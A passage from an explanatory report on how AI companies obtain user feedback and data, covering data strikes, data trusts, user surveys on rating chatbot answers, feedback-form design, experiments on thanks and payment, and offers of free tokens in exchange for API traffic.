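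The Cambridge Analytica case shows the mechanism on a much larger scale. About 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality app, and the consultancy used their data to infer detailed information about more than 50 million people, according to VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of developers' privacy policies, similarly warns that personal details in a chatbot's training data can let the model make inferences about people who have never used it. It adds that most users won't opt out of training unless the company clearly prompts them or makes it easy. Yet in a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents called chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents rejected trading emails, search histories or access to their devices for premium features. The externality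 may partly explain this gap between opinion and behaviour, but inertia could also explain it.

The two accounts of supply are compatible because they concern different data. When a user corrects the opening date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the correction contains a fact about the bridge, but the conversation stored with it may also reveal the user's job, health and family. A company can therefore have too few careful corrections and too many private conversations. Paying for corrections could ease the shortage, but paying for whole conversations would encourage people to reveal still more about others.

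Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hope that competition between companies will raise the price of data, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't fix low prices and excessive sharing, and may make people worse off. They propose an intermediary that would remove whatever each user's data reveals about other people. This is straightforward in a model that represents each person as a single number, but much harder with, for example, a conversation about a user's marriage.

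### Dividing a billion dollars

Suppose an AI company sets aside $1 billion a year for its 1 billion users. An equal split gives each of them $1. If the company instead pays only the most useful 1%, those 10 million people get $100 each.

An equal split treats users alike and requires no measurement, but it gives nobody a reason to contribute, since everyone gets the dollar anyway. The $100 prize gives them only a weak one. Suppose five hours of careful feedback raises someone's chance of a prize from 1% to 10%. The expected gain is $9, or $1.80 an hour, and it disappears if everyone else also works harder, because the number of prizes is fixed. Paying a set price for each useful correction would avoid this competition, but the company would have to decide which corrections were useful.

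Paying people for how useful their feedback is can favor those who put in less effort. A physician who spots a dangerous dose in ten seconds may help more than a conscientious user who spends an evening correcting trivia. Paying the physician is efficient if it brings in corrections the company wouldn't otherwise get. Whether it is fair depends on whether one thinks people deserve payment for results or for effort.

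Efficiency and fairness can also favor paying different people. A programmer who runs into the same bug forty times a day will report it without pay, so paying her wouldn't produce more feedback. To get more, the company should pay knowledgeable people who now stay silent. But in fairness, it might owe more to the programmer, and to everyone whose past conversations have trained its models, than to those people.

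*Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulated payments of this kind on ten datasets. The method estimated how much a model's errors would change without a given piece of data, and based each contributor's payment on that estimate. Some versions distributed the money much more unequally than income is distributed in the United States. In many cases the median payment to one demographic group was less than 80% of the median for another. The simulations used simple classification tasks, not chatbots. They also rewarded data people had already supplied, so they don't show whether payment would improve contributions.

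### Withholding data together

Since one user's departure makes almost no difference, users might do better by acting together. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues propose a data union that would control companies' access to its members' data. The union could call a strike by closing that access, and could also certify the quality of the data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the power that users have because companies depend on their data. Users can exert this power by withholding or deleting data, supplying misleading data, or giving their data to a competitor.

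Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against a film recommender. Their smaller dataset held 1 million ratings from 6,040 people. They measured the share of each person's highly rated films that appeared near the top of the recommender's list. The share was 77.4% with everyone's data, and 1.4 percentage points lower if the recommender simply ranked films by their average rating. When a random 30% of users withheld their data, the recommender lost 50.2% of this gain from personalisation, a fall of only 0.7 points. Vincent, Hecht and Sen argue, however, that small gains in accuracy can be worth a great deal commercially, and cite an estimate that personalisation was worth $1 billion to Netflix.

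On a dataset twenty times larger, the same 30% strike removed 37.0% of the gain. Most of that loss fell on the strikers, who got unpersonalised recommendations because the system no longer had their ratings. Users who didn't join lost 4.2% of the gain, compared with 25.4% on the smaller dataset. In a *boycott*, where the 30% stopped using the service, the share of hits on the smaller dataset fell from 77.4% to 53.9%, mainly because all the boycotters' favourite films count as misses.

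These results suggest that a chatbot strike would be weaker than a recommender strike. A user who switches off training still gets the same model as everyone else, so strikers lose nothing by joining. But the company loses only the value that their data had for other people, which was small in the larger simulation. On the accuracy curve, losing half of the 10,000 contributors would also have little effect, lowering accuracy from 0.93 to about 0.92. Opting out also doesn't undo earlier training. *Data Leverage* notes that the effect of deleting old data depends on whether regulators force companies to retrain or delete their models, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 with a company's facial recognition models.

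A strike can do more damage in one area when the strikers share an interest in it. When half of the horror fans in the smaller dataset withheld their ratings, recommendations for the remaining horror fans lost about seven times as much accuracy as those for other users. By the same logic, a few hundred specialists who stopped correcting a chatbot's answers in their field might matter more to the company than a million casual users who stopped rating recipes.

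For everyone else, the main obstacle is getting enough people to join a strike. Vincent, Hecht and Sen considered participation by 30% of users realistic because surveys had found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some time chosen or avoided a product for political reasons, but those people had not all acted against the same company at the same time. For Netflix, 30% meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI, claimed 1.5 million participants when *A Short Guide* appeared in 2026. A strike also has its own free-rider problem, because any concession it wins benefits users who didn't take part.

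Giving data to a competitor may require fewer people. *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, by Vincent and Hecht, reports simulations in which 20% of users could in some cases bring a small competitor 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance. Returns to data diminish, so data that the large company would hardly miss can be very valuable to a company that has little. A chatbot competitor would also need a great deal of money and computing power.

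*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes permanent organisations that would negotiate payment for data and limits on how companies use it. The paper is mainly about journalists, researchers and creative professionals, but it explicitly includes records from people's use of language models. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competing sellers drive its price towards zero. Sellers who agree on terms can avoid this, but competition law may treat their agreement as a cartel. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want regulators to declare such bargaining legal, though they admit that a powerful enough group of sellers could harm the market too. They also repeat the efficiency claim, expecting people with a stake in the proceeds to supply better data, but they don't test it.

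### A public data trust

A government could bargain for users without recruiting them. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a national *data trust*, whose trustees would manage training data in the public interest. It would collect text from the internet, data from the country's users and the judgements of paid annotators, then license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue. The money would go into public funds, which could, for example, give grants to artists whose work helped to train image generators. Canada already does something similar with a levy on cassettes and CDs.

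A trust of this kind doesn't have to calculate what each person's data is worth, so it avoids the choice between paying everyone $1 and paying a few people $100. But it pays people the same whether or not they write better corrections, so it gives them no financial reason to do so. It therefore addresses the fairness claim but not the efficiency claim.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a trust strong enough to do this would need a lot of political support. It would also have to check that developers weren't secretly training on other data. Chatbot companies would be particularly difficult to deal with because they already hold their users' conversations and would have to give up control of them. Both a trust and a union lose bargaining power if companies can do without human data. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with feedback written by a model produced a better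 combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than training with human feedback alone.

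## Surveys and interviews: what users say about giving feedback

The contribution game does not establish what ordinary users gain from rating an answer or what deters those who never rate. Researchers have asked users about both, though mostly in small or self-selected groups.

### Who rates, and why

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after its release. They advertised the survey on their own social media accounts and on forums popular with AI enthusiasts, and recruited more people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 526, 400 had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 331 had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 152 had written a comment, which ChatGPT allowed only after a click. Of those who had clicked, 213 said they did so at least half the times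 they used ChatGPT, but only 40 of the commenters said they wrote comments that often.

The 76% figure for rating answers depends partly on whom Cooper and Zafiroglu invited, so it can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general. Because they wanted to learn about people who give feedback, they screened people on Prolific by asking whether they used chatbots and had submitted feedback. The forum members had volunteered for a survey about feedback, and 41% of all respondents had made more than casual use of AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Even a random sample of ChatGPT users would have consisted of early adopters, since only about 15% of American adults had tried it by then.

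The survey is more useful for showing why people say they give feedback. The 152 commenters could tick several reasons for their latest comment and then had to name the main one. Cooper and Zafiroglu counted a tick as one point and a main reason as two. "To contribute to AI development" got 159 points, compared with 94 for commenting on a particular use, 74 for reporting a bug, 73 for suggesting features and 32 for social or ethical concerns.

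This fits the repaired version of the contribution game, in which people help because they like helping. But contributing to AI development is also the most flattering reason on the list, which had no option for irritation or habit. Someone who commented because a wrong answer annoyed them might well have ticked that reason.

Only 17 of the 152 commenters had heard back from OpenAI, though 15 of them were satisfied with the response. Of the 152, 44 agreed that OpenAI had addressed the reason for their comment, 36 disagreed and 72 did neither, presumably because most of the 72 couldn't tell. Even so, 416 of the 524 respondents who answered the question expected to give feedback in future, but most of those 416 had never written a comment, and people who only click thumbs up or down probably don't expect a reply.

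### What stops people

Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked people who had used none of the three controls why they hadn't, and 78 answered:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the option | 27 |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, so felt no need | 17 |
| Unsure how to do it | 7 |
| Other | 5 |
| Dissatisfied, but didn't believe feedback would lead to improvements | 1 |

A third of these people didn't know the feedback buttons were there, so they had never decided whether to use them. The contribution game doesn't account for this, because it assumes that silent users have weighed the effort against the benefit.

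Two later studies were much smaller, but the researchers could ask follow-up questions. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 experienced chatbot users from technology companies and universities, and five people, including teachers and retirees, with little experience using chatbots for complex work. The interviews mostly covered in-conversation feedback. Frik and colleagues, a team from Berkeley and eBay, watched 13 eBay users report invented problems with the site's AI features. They also had 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal experts, assess the feedback controls of 12 products.

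The eBay study suggests that feedback controls can still be hard to find. Of the 40 products the team inspected, eight had no feedback control, and in some of the others users had to hover over the answer, hold a finger on it or open a menu to reach one. All 13 testers noticed thumbs placed below an answer, but some overlooked thumbs placed on top of an image. Some testers with a serious problem to report, such as harmful output, thought the thumbs were just a vote and looked for something more official. Testers also disagreed about whether a thumb rated the latest answer or the whole feature. A company that counts thumbs-downs may therefore miss some of the worst complaints and misread others.

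Effort came up most clearly in the interviews. Typing a correction is worth the effort only if the chatbot then gets the answer right, and Sharma and colleagues' interviewees had often found that it didn't. They repeated the request, started a new chat, tried another company's model or finished the job by hand. One said, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting", and another stopped giving feedback once a chatbot had got basic things wrong more than twice. Although these people badly wanted a right answer, they gave the developer little it could learn from.

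Some could see that an answer was wrong but couldn't describe the fault, so they made vague requests such as "Improve the flow". One held back because they were still learning from the chatbot's answers. Frik and colleagues' testers had a similar difficulty with forms. They doubted that they could recognise a copyright or privacy violation, and some weren't sure how bias would apply to eBay's AI features. The forms can add to the difficulty, since some of the products offered reasons such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", which mean little to anyone outside an AI company.

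The studies differ most on whether people doubt that anyone reads their feedback. Only one of the 78 silent users in the survey chose that reason, while some of the eBay testers raised it themselves. The wording of the survey probably explains part of the difference. Its option combined dissatisfaction with ChatGPT and doubt about feedback, so someone who liked ChatGPT but assumed nobody read the comments would have picked another answer. Some users who chose "Not enough time or interest" may also have had doubts, and might have found the time if they had been sure that reports led to fixes.

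The main obstacle seems to depend on the kind of feedback. Clicking a thumb takes hardly any effort, and 420 of 442 survey respondents called ChatGPT's controls easy to use, so the main problem is noticing the button. To correct a chatbot, users must find the right words and believe that it will act on them. Doubt about whether anyone reads the feedback should matter most for written reports, which take longer and usually bring no visible result.

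Sharma and colleagues describe four barriers to correcting a chatbot. *Common ground* fails when the chatbot loses track of the goal and the user starts again or gives up. *Verifiability* fails when the chatbot makes things up and the user stops checking its work because it takes too long. *Communication* fails when the user can't explain the fault and the chatbot doesn't ask. *Informativeness* fails when the chatbot does more or less than the user wanted, and the user replies with nothing more useful than "try again". In each case, a vague correction gives the chatbot less to work with, and the next bad answer makes the user less willing to explain.

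Sharma and colleagues sorted what people had said using four rules of cooperative conversation proposed by the philosopher Paul Grice, so it isn't surprising that they found four barriers, one for each rule. The list is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often each problem occurs.

### What the controls ask for

Cooper and Zafiroglu mainly argue that the design of the controls limits what users tell a company. ChatGPT's buttons let one person judge one answer. Users can't see what others thought, discuss a rating with them, or change it after learning more. Cooper and Zafiroglu think this encourages short, individual comments about performance and discourages discussion of wider questions, such as what chatbots should be for. OpenAI's launch announcement had asked for feedback about harms and new risks, so the company apparently wanted more than the buttons collected. Of the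 526 respondents, 103 had given feedback through other channels, including 42 on Twitter and 17 on Reddit, but only ten had contacted OpenAI.

The survey doesn't show that the buttons caused this. All the respondents had used the same interface, and people in the middle of a task may care more about a wrong answer than about AI's place in society. To separate the two explanations, a company would have to give similar users different forms and compare what they wrote. Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to hold continuing public discussions about the purpose of their models, and doubt that better buttons could replace those discussions. They may be right, but a company that wants to find wrong dates mostly needs the buttons.

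Frik and colleagues found that the preset reasons on the products' feedback forms always covered the quality of the answer, but only some forms included bias, harm or offensive content, and these options were sometimes hidden in a submenu. Users who don't see such an option may not realise that the company wants to hear about the problem.

Few forms explained what users would gain from filling them in. A typical line was that feedback would help improve the model, which sounds like a benefit to the company. Frik and colleagues recommend naming a benefit to the user instead, such as better recommendations. But promising a personal benefit would usually mislead people unless the product stores each user's preferences.

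Many products also didn't thank the user. Some showed only "feedback submitted" or a tick that faded away. The testers liked a short thank-you message, and several thought it meant eBay would take their feedback seriously. Only an experiment could show whether thanking people makes them give more feedback.

Most of the products gave no indication of what data would accompany a rating, who would see it or how the company would use it. Where there was a privacy notice, it usually appeared after the user had clicked a thumb, and in some cases after the vote had been sent. This matters because both OpenAI and Anthropic store the whole conversation with a vote. Many of the testers expected eBay to receive the exchange that had gone wrong, but only two thought it might also receive data such as their location or purchase history. Most weren't worried, and some wanted eBay to have their user ID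 so that it could contact them. But they were discussing invented problems with shopping tools, and might have felt differently if the conversation had been about their health.

### Two redesigns

Frik and colleagues' prototype for eBay opened a form when the user clicked a thumb icon. For negative feedback, the form offered eight preset reasons and a text box, both clearly marked as optional, along with a privacy notice. After sending the form, the user saw a thank-you message and had six seconds to withdraw the feedback.

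Most testers liked the preset reasons, partly because they thought these would help eBay send the complaint to the right people. They preferred short labels such as "Technical problem" to full sentences. After watching them, the team recommended merging three overlapping categories about harm, bias and offence into two and adding "Other". It also recommended putting "potential" before legal, copyright and privacy issues, so that users wouldn't feel they needed legal knowledge to complain. One tester objected that the word "optional" excuses people from giving details. The team kept it because a user who believes the details are compulsory may leave without sending the vote.

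Testers said that a prototype form designed specifically for AI features made them more confident that eBay would use what they wrote. This doesn't show that the form would bring in more or better feedback. The researchers asked each tester to report a problem and paid them $50, and they didn't measure how many people would have reported one unprompted. eBay also funded two of the four authors, employed the other two and reviewed the manuscript, although the two authors from outside the company ran the user tests.

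Sharma and colleagues compared ordinary ChatGPT with their redesign, FeedbackGPT. It let users highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, or compare two versions. It could also explain how it had interpreted a correction, suggest improvements to a draft message, and ask questions to help the user work out what was wrong. Twenty people completed two writing tasks, such as a fellowship application, one with each system in random order. They had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task.

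| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Participants' rating of the finished text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The improvements in relevance, specificity and length were statistically significant, but the differences in clarity and in the rating of the finished text were not. Some of the extra length may come from the highlighted passages that FeedbackGPT added to participants' messages. The researchers tested all the tools together, so the results don't show which ones helped.

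Participants found it easier to give feedback with FeedbackGPT, but some reported more mental effort, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of finding the right feedback still fell on them. They gave the developer better feedback without getting a noticeably better text. People in a study will do this because the researcher has asked them to, but a user with a deadline might well ignore the tools. The participants were also volunteers from technology companies and universities who already knew chatbots well.

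### How far self-reports can be trusted

The FeedbackGPT participants believed the system helped them express their feedback, but the researchers who coded their messages found no significant gain in clarity. People can misjudge both how well and how often they give feedback.

More than half of the raters in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey said they gave a rating at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis that found typed feedback in fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of feedback and very different groups of people. But Cooper and Zafiroglu had no access to OpenAI's records, so they couldn't check respondents' answers.

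Research on other products gives reason to doubt users' reports of their own behavior. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites a finding that Facebook users overestimated the time they spent on the site but underestimated how often they visited. Users could also misjudge in either direction how often they rate responses, since a rating takes a second and is easy to forget. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) paired a survey of users with an analysis of their conversations because survey answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do.

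Questions about the future are even harder to answer. Most of Frik and colleagues' testers thought attaching a screenshot to a complaint could be useful, but when asked whether they would do it, many said probably not. A company that asked only whether the feature would be useful might have built a tool that hardly anyone used.

Researchers can reduce errors of memory by asking people about a conversation while it is happening. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people on Prolific chat with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing. Participants recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply, in notes the chatbot couldn't see. The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but the messages contained only 450. Still, 72% of the noted reactions were approving, so a user who says nothing is more likely to be content than annoyed.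 A developer couldn't easily use a language model to tell which silent users are annoyed. Predictions of people's reactions by three leading models, based on the conversation, averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 (no similarity to the real note) to 5 (a full match).

The paper acknowledges that the method has its own weakness. People who know they must write down a reaction may form a sharper one than they otherwise would, and some of the 1,000 complaints may exist only because a researcher asked for them.

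## Experiments and company offers: thanks, recognition and payment

The testers in the eBay study liked being thanked. Researchers can test whether thanks bring in more feedback by thanking some people at random and comparing how much the thanked and unthanked groups contribute afterwards. One large experiment of this kind ran on a programmers' forum shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

### An upvote from a stranger

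For *Good Question!*, researchers gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022. Each day, a script picked about 80 questions to upvote and another 200 for comparison. Half of the 80 got one upvote, and the other half got two, two hours apart. The askers didn't know about the experiment. The researchers lost track of about a third of the questions, mostly because someone had deleted them, which left 22,856 people whose later activity they could follow.

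| Within four weeks | No upvote from the researchers | One or two upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% |

These are relative increases of 6.3% and 12.9%. By twelve weeks the effect on asking had almost disappeared, but people who had received an upvote were still 6.4% more likely to have answered a question. The second upvote had no detectable effect, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

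The effect on answering is more surprising, since someone whose question gets an upvote has no selfish reason to start answering other people's. Part of the explanation is that an upvote also moves a question up the site's rankings, where more people see it. Among questions that had no answer at the start, upvotes raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points, so some people may have helped others because a stranger had just helped them.

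The researchers checked how much of the effect could have come from upvotes attracting answers. In the same group, upvotes raised the share of people who asked another question by 2.7 points. For answers to explain all of that increase, getting one would have to make a person about 34 points more likely to ask again (2.7 divided by 0.079). But among people who had received no upvote from the researchers, those who got an answer were only about 7 points more likely to ask again. Most of the effect on asking must therefore have come from the upvote itself, or from the notification and reputation points that came with it. For answering other people's questions, the increase needed was 29 points and the observed difference was 19, so the answers people received could explain up to about two-thirds of that effect.

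Fewer of the upvoted questions disappeared than of the others, so the groups may not have been fully comparable by the end. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, the combined effect of one or two upvotes on both asking and answering could be zero or slightly negative, but the effects of a single upvote remain positive. The researchers also measured only whether people contributed, not the quality of their contributions.

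An upvote on Stack Overflow differs from the automatic thank-you message a chatbot user gets for clicking thumbs-down. The upvote comes from another person and adds 10 points to a public reputation score, which was a lot for the typical person in the experiment, who had 15, while the thank-you goes to everyone who clicks, whatever they wrote. A note telling a user that someone had read their report, or that it had led to a fix, would be more like an upvote. Even if such a note worked as well as the upvote, most users who don't give feedback now still wouldn't. If 1% of answers now get a rating, a 12.9% increase would raise the figure to 1.13%.

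Public recognition seems to have larger effects. *Good Question!* cites experiments on Wikipedia in which symbolic awards raised the share of editors who stayed by roughly 20%, and awards from fellow editors raised productivity by 60%. But Wikipedia's editors can see each other's awards, whereas a chatbot's users mostly don't know of each other.

### How a reward can reduce effort

If thanks have a small effect, a company might try paying contributors. The risk is *crowding out*, in which offering a reward makes people less willing to do something they would have done anyway.

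*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic 1973 experiment by the psychologist Mark Lepper and his colleagues, which involved preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Some children drew for a promised reward, some got a reward as a surprise, and some got nothing. When the children were later free to do as they liked, those who had expected the reward spent less time drawing than the others. Their drawings were also slightly worse. One explanation is that people work out their own motives by watching what they do, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize was the reason. Another is that a promised reward feels controlling.

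*Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) reviews the experiments that followed. Payment reduced people's interest when it depended on how well they did, but fixed or unexpected payments did not. Praise such as "Very good, that's the fastest this one has been done yet" increased their interest. This suggests that thanking users is less likely to reduce their interest than paying them by results.

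These experiments mainly tested what happens after the reward ends. That matters to a company planning a month-long promotion, because ratings might fall below their old level when it ends. The results apply less well in another respect, because few people can enjoy pressing a thumb icon the way a child enjoys drawing. Payment could instead damage the feeling of helping, which was the main reason commenters gave in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey.

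Gneezy and Rustichini wanted to know what payment does while people are still receiving it. For the experiments they later published as *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), they gave 160 students in Haifa a quiz of 50 questions, chosen so that the score would depend mostly on effort. Every student got 60 shekels for coming, or about $17. Three of the four groups also earned money for each right answer:

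| Pay per right answer | Average score | Students scoring below 16, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekels (3 cents) | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel (29 cents) | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels (86 cents) | 34.1 | 0 |

Students paid 3 cents an answer did worse than unpaid students, largely because more of them gave up. Eight paid students got no answers right, compared with four unpaid students. Among students who scored at least 16, the paid group averaged 30.7 and the unpaid group 33.1, a gap small enough to be chance. Even the gap among all students is weak evidence, since one that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

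Their other experiment is closer to user feedback, because it involved volunteers working for a cause. Pairs of high-school students collected door to door for charity. Pairs offered nothing raised 239 shekels on average, those offered 1% of what they collected raised 154, and those offered 10% raised 219. So paying students 10% did no better than appealing to their goodwill, and paying them 1% did worse, though here too the evidence for the drop is weak.

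People don't seem to expect this. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn a shekel for every right answer a quiz-taker gave, and let them choose whether to give the quiz-taker a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay, giving up money for what was on average a worse result. A product manager who offers a cent per thumbs-up could easily make the same mistake.

The quiz results also show that students' scores depended on more than pay. Rydval and Ortmann, in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, reanalysed the results and found that the median student in the best group scored 13 answers higher than the median student in the worst. But the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles within the group that earned 1 shekel an answer was also 13 answers. Rydval and Ortmann attributed such differences to ability, although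 they had no separate measure of it. If they are right, a company that wants good corrections should consider whom it asks at least as carefully as how much it pays.

The harm that crowding out could do also depends on how many people already contribute. Suppose 10 users in 1,000 write useful reports without pay, and an insultingly small payment drives away five of them. The company would need to attract only six of the other 990 to have more contributors than before. The quality of the reports could still fall if the five who left were experts who cared about the product and the six who joined wanted the money.

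### The argument for relying on interest

Santy and colleagues think AI developers rely too heavily on pay to motivate contributors. They argue that people who are paid per task look for the quickest way to finish it, which now often means getting a language model to do it. When developers respond with higher pay and tighter checks, the work feels even more like an obligation, and people take more shortcuts. Splitting the work into tiny tasks makes this worse, because people can't see what their part is for. They contrast this with Wikipedia and Reddit, where people contribute a lot of good material for free because they find it meaningful or enjoy the company.

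Santy and colleagues would rather have developers build things that people want to use for their own sake and that produce data as they are used. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a home while it cleans the floor. The ESP Game, which appeared in 2004, had players tag pictures together for fun and produced millions of image labels. If a developer wants to reward the players, Santy and colleagues suggest doing so afterwards, without promising it in advance, much as Lepper's group did with its surprise rewards. That would be hard to keep up in a chatbot with millions of users, because once some had received a surprise reward, others would hear of it and start to expect one.

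Wikipedia's editors and paid annotators are different people doing different work, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pay. The editors choose subjects they know and care about, while a paid annotator labels whatever comes next. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that few games built to collect data have lasted, and that they know of no lasting effort of this kind in machine learning. ReCAPTCHA, the test that makes website visitors identify pictures to prove they are human, has lasted, but it frustrates people and gives them little choice.

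Their argument works best for feedback that users give to get something done. A programmer who tells a coding assistant that it has edited the wrong file does so for her own benefit, and paying her would only give her a reason to complain more often than she needs to. The argument works less well for the thumbs-up button, since most people have no interest in pressing it to begin with, so payment can't reduce that interest.

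### Evidence that pay raises effort

Santy and colleagues themselves cite several studies in which higher pay led to more effort. In one of the largest experiments on the subject, DellaVigna and Pope (*What Motivates Effort?*, 2017) paid 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers who got an extra cent for every 100 points scored 33% higher than those whose pay didn't depend on their score, and a rate of 10 cents raised the score by another 7%.

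Another group got only a tenth of a cent for every 100 points, or about 2 cents for the whole ten minutes. They scored 24% higher than workers with no extra pay, which is evidence against the idea that very small payments insult people into giving up. The 208 academics who forecast the results had expected this payment to reduce effort by 12% on average.

Unlike the charity collectors, these workers had come to earn money, and their task was dull, so they had little enthusiasm for the money to displace. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, note that reviews of the research agree that pay improves performance on uninteresting work but disagree about interesting work. Most people probably find rating a chatbot's answers more dull than interesting.

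DellaVigna and Pope also tried encouragement that cost nothing, such as comparing workers with others or telling them that the task mattered. This raised effort by 15% to 21%, nearly as much as the tiny payment did. In two other groups, where points earned money for charity, workers tried equally hard whether the charity got 1 cent or 10 cents for every 100 points. This fits the $w$ in the contribution game, which stands for what people get from the act of helping, regardless of how much good it does. A chatbot company could tell its users that their reports matter, but it may gain little by telling them how much.

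Pressing keys is an unusually simple task because more presses are always better. People paid a cent for each chatbot answer they rate can earn more by reading less carefully. Laux and colleagues tested a task closer to rating, paying 307 annotators £4.50 each to label images. Some were also offered a £3 bonus for accuracy, and the instructions varied from vague standards to explicit rules. The bonus made annotators 3% more accurate, while clear rules made them 14% more accurate than vague standards did. The group given both clear rules and the bonus got about 87% of the labels right but took 32% longer per image than the fastest group, which had neither.

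Chatbot users rate answers without such rules, so a line of explanation might improve their ratings more than a payment would. But the annotators had to read their instructions, while a user in the middle of a task can ignore an explanation. The accuracy bonus also depended on the researchers knowing the right label for each image. A company that paid users for accurate ratings would need a similar way to check them, or a peer prediction scheme, with the difficulties those schemes have.

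None of these experiments paid people to rate a chatbot they were already using. Together, they suggest that payment would produce more ratings, but that very small payments might drive away some of the people who now help for free. They also suggest that the number of ratings and the amount paid are poor indicators of how carefully people judged.

### OpenAI's contest for useful criticism

OpenAI offered rewards for careful feedback on ChatGPT the day it released the chatbot, November 30, 2022. Its *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* let adults with an account submit examples of harmful or untruthful answers through ChatGPT's feedback form until the end of that year. People could enter repeatedly but win only once, and residents of several countries, including Brazil and Italy, were not eligible. OpenAI would give up to 20 winners $500 each in credits for its API, the service through which software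 sends requests to its models.

Three OpenAI employees judged the entries on three equally weighted criteria. They looked for feedback that helped the company understand risks in ordinary use, feedback that was new to it, and suggestions for hearing from a wider range of people. The tenth person to report the same error would therefore score badly, as would someone who clicked thumbs-down a thousand times. Companies that pay bug bounties for reports of security flaws reward usefulness in a similar way.

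The contest was cheap, at most $10,000 in credits, but this also made it a weak incentive. If 2,000 people had entered with equal chances, each entry would have been worth $5. DellaVigna and Pope found that workers put in less effort for a chance of a payment than for a certain payment with the same expected value. The credits were also of little use to people who didn't write software. Those who did may have been unusually good at finding faults in a language model, but they were not typical of ChatGPT's users.

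### Free tokens and discounts in return for traffic

Developers have since made larger and longer-lasting offers, but for permission to look at what customers send to their models. In December 2024 OpenAI began giving free daily use of its models to organisations that share their API traffic. It planned to end the programme at the end of April 2025, but in *Good News! Extended* it announced an extension and promised 30 days' notice before stopping. The offer was still open in September 2026.

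Under the terms in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an eligible organisation gets up to 1 million free tokens a day on the larger models and 10 million on the smaller ones. Organisations in the two lowest of OpenAI's five usage tiers get a quarter of that. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the larger-model allowance would be worth up to $150 a month, far more than anyone is likely to earn from a feedback contest. Only an organisation's owner can switch sharing on. Enterprise customers and accounts whose agreements bar OpenAI from keeping any of their data can't join, and some other organisations never receive the offer.

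Anthropic has a similar programme for Claude Code. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* explains that an organisation can let the company train on its coding sessions, which Anthropic then stores for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves. In 2025 Anthropic gave members a discount on each token until July 31, and by November 2026 its description of the programme no longer mentioned one. Enough organisations may have been willing to share their sessions without a discount, or the sessions may not have been worth it, but we can't tell which without membership figures from before and after the change.

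The third offer, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had harsher terms. According to a copy of xAI's *Free Credits Program*, a team that had already spent $5 could get $150 in API credits every month by sharing its requests, but could never opt out afterward. Teams in the European Union, Britain and three other European countries were not eligible. The offer has probably closed. Yangmao AI's *Grok API free credits* (2026) advised developers in June to treat it as over unless it still appeared in their account.

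These companies buy *traffic*, meaning the requests people send and the answers the model gives. Traffic shows a developer what people use its models for and where conversations go wrong, but it contains judgements only incidentally. If the exchange about the Sydney Harbour Bridge had taken place in a travel app built on OpenAI's API, the user's correction, with the right date in it, would have counted as a couple of dozen tokens of traffic. A long document pasted in for a summary might have counted as 20,000 and earned the app's owner far more free use.

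The payment also goes to the wrong party if the aim is better feedback. The organisation that runs the app receives the tokens, while the user who knew the date receives nothing and may not know that OpenAI has the conversation. OpenAI requires the organisation to confirm that it has permission to share the data, which the organisation has to arrange with its users. The organisation has an incentive to send more traffic, up to the daily limit, but gains nothing by asking its users whether the answers were right.

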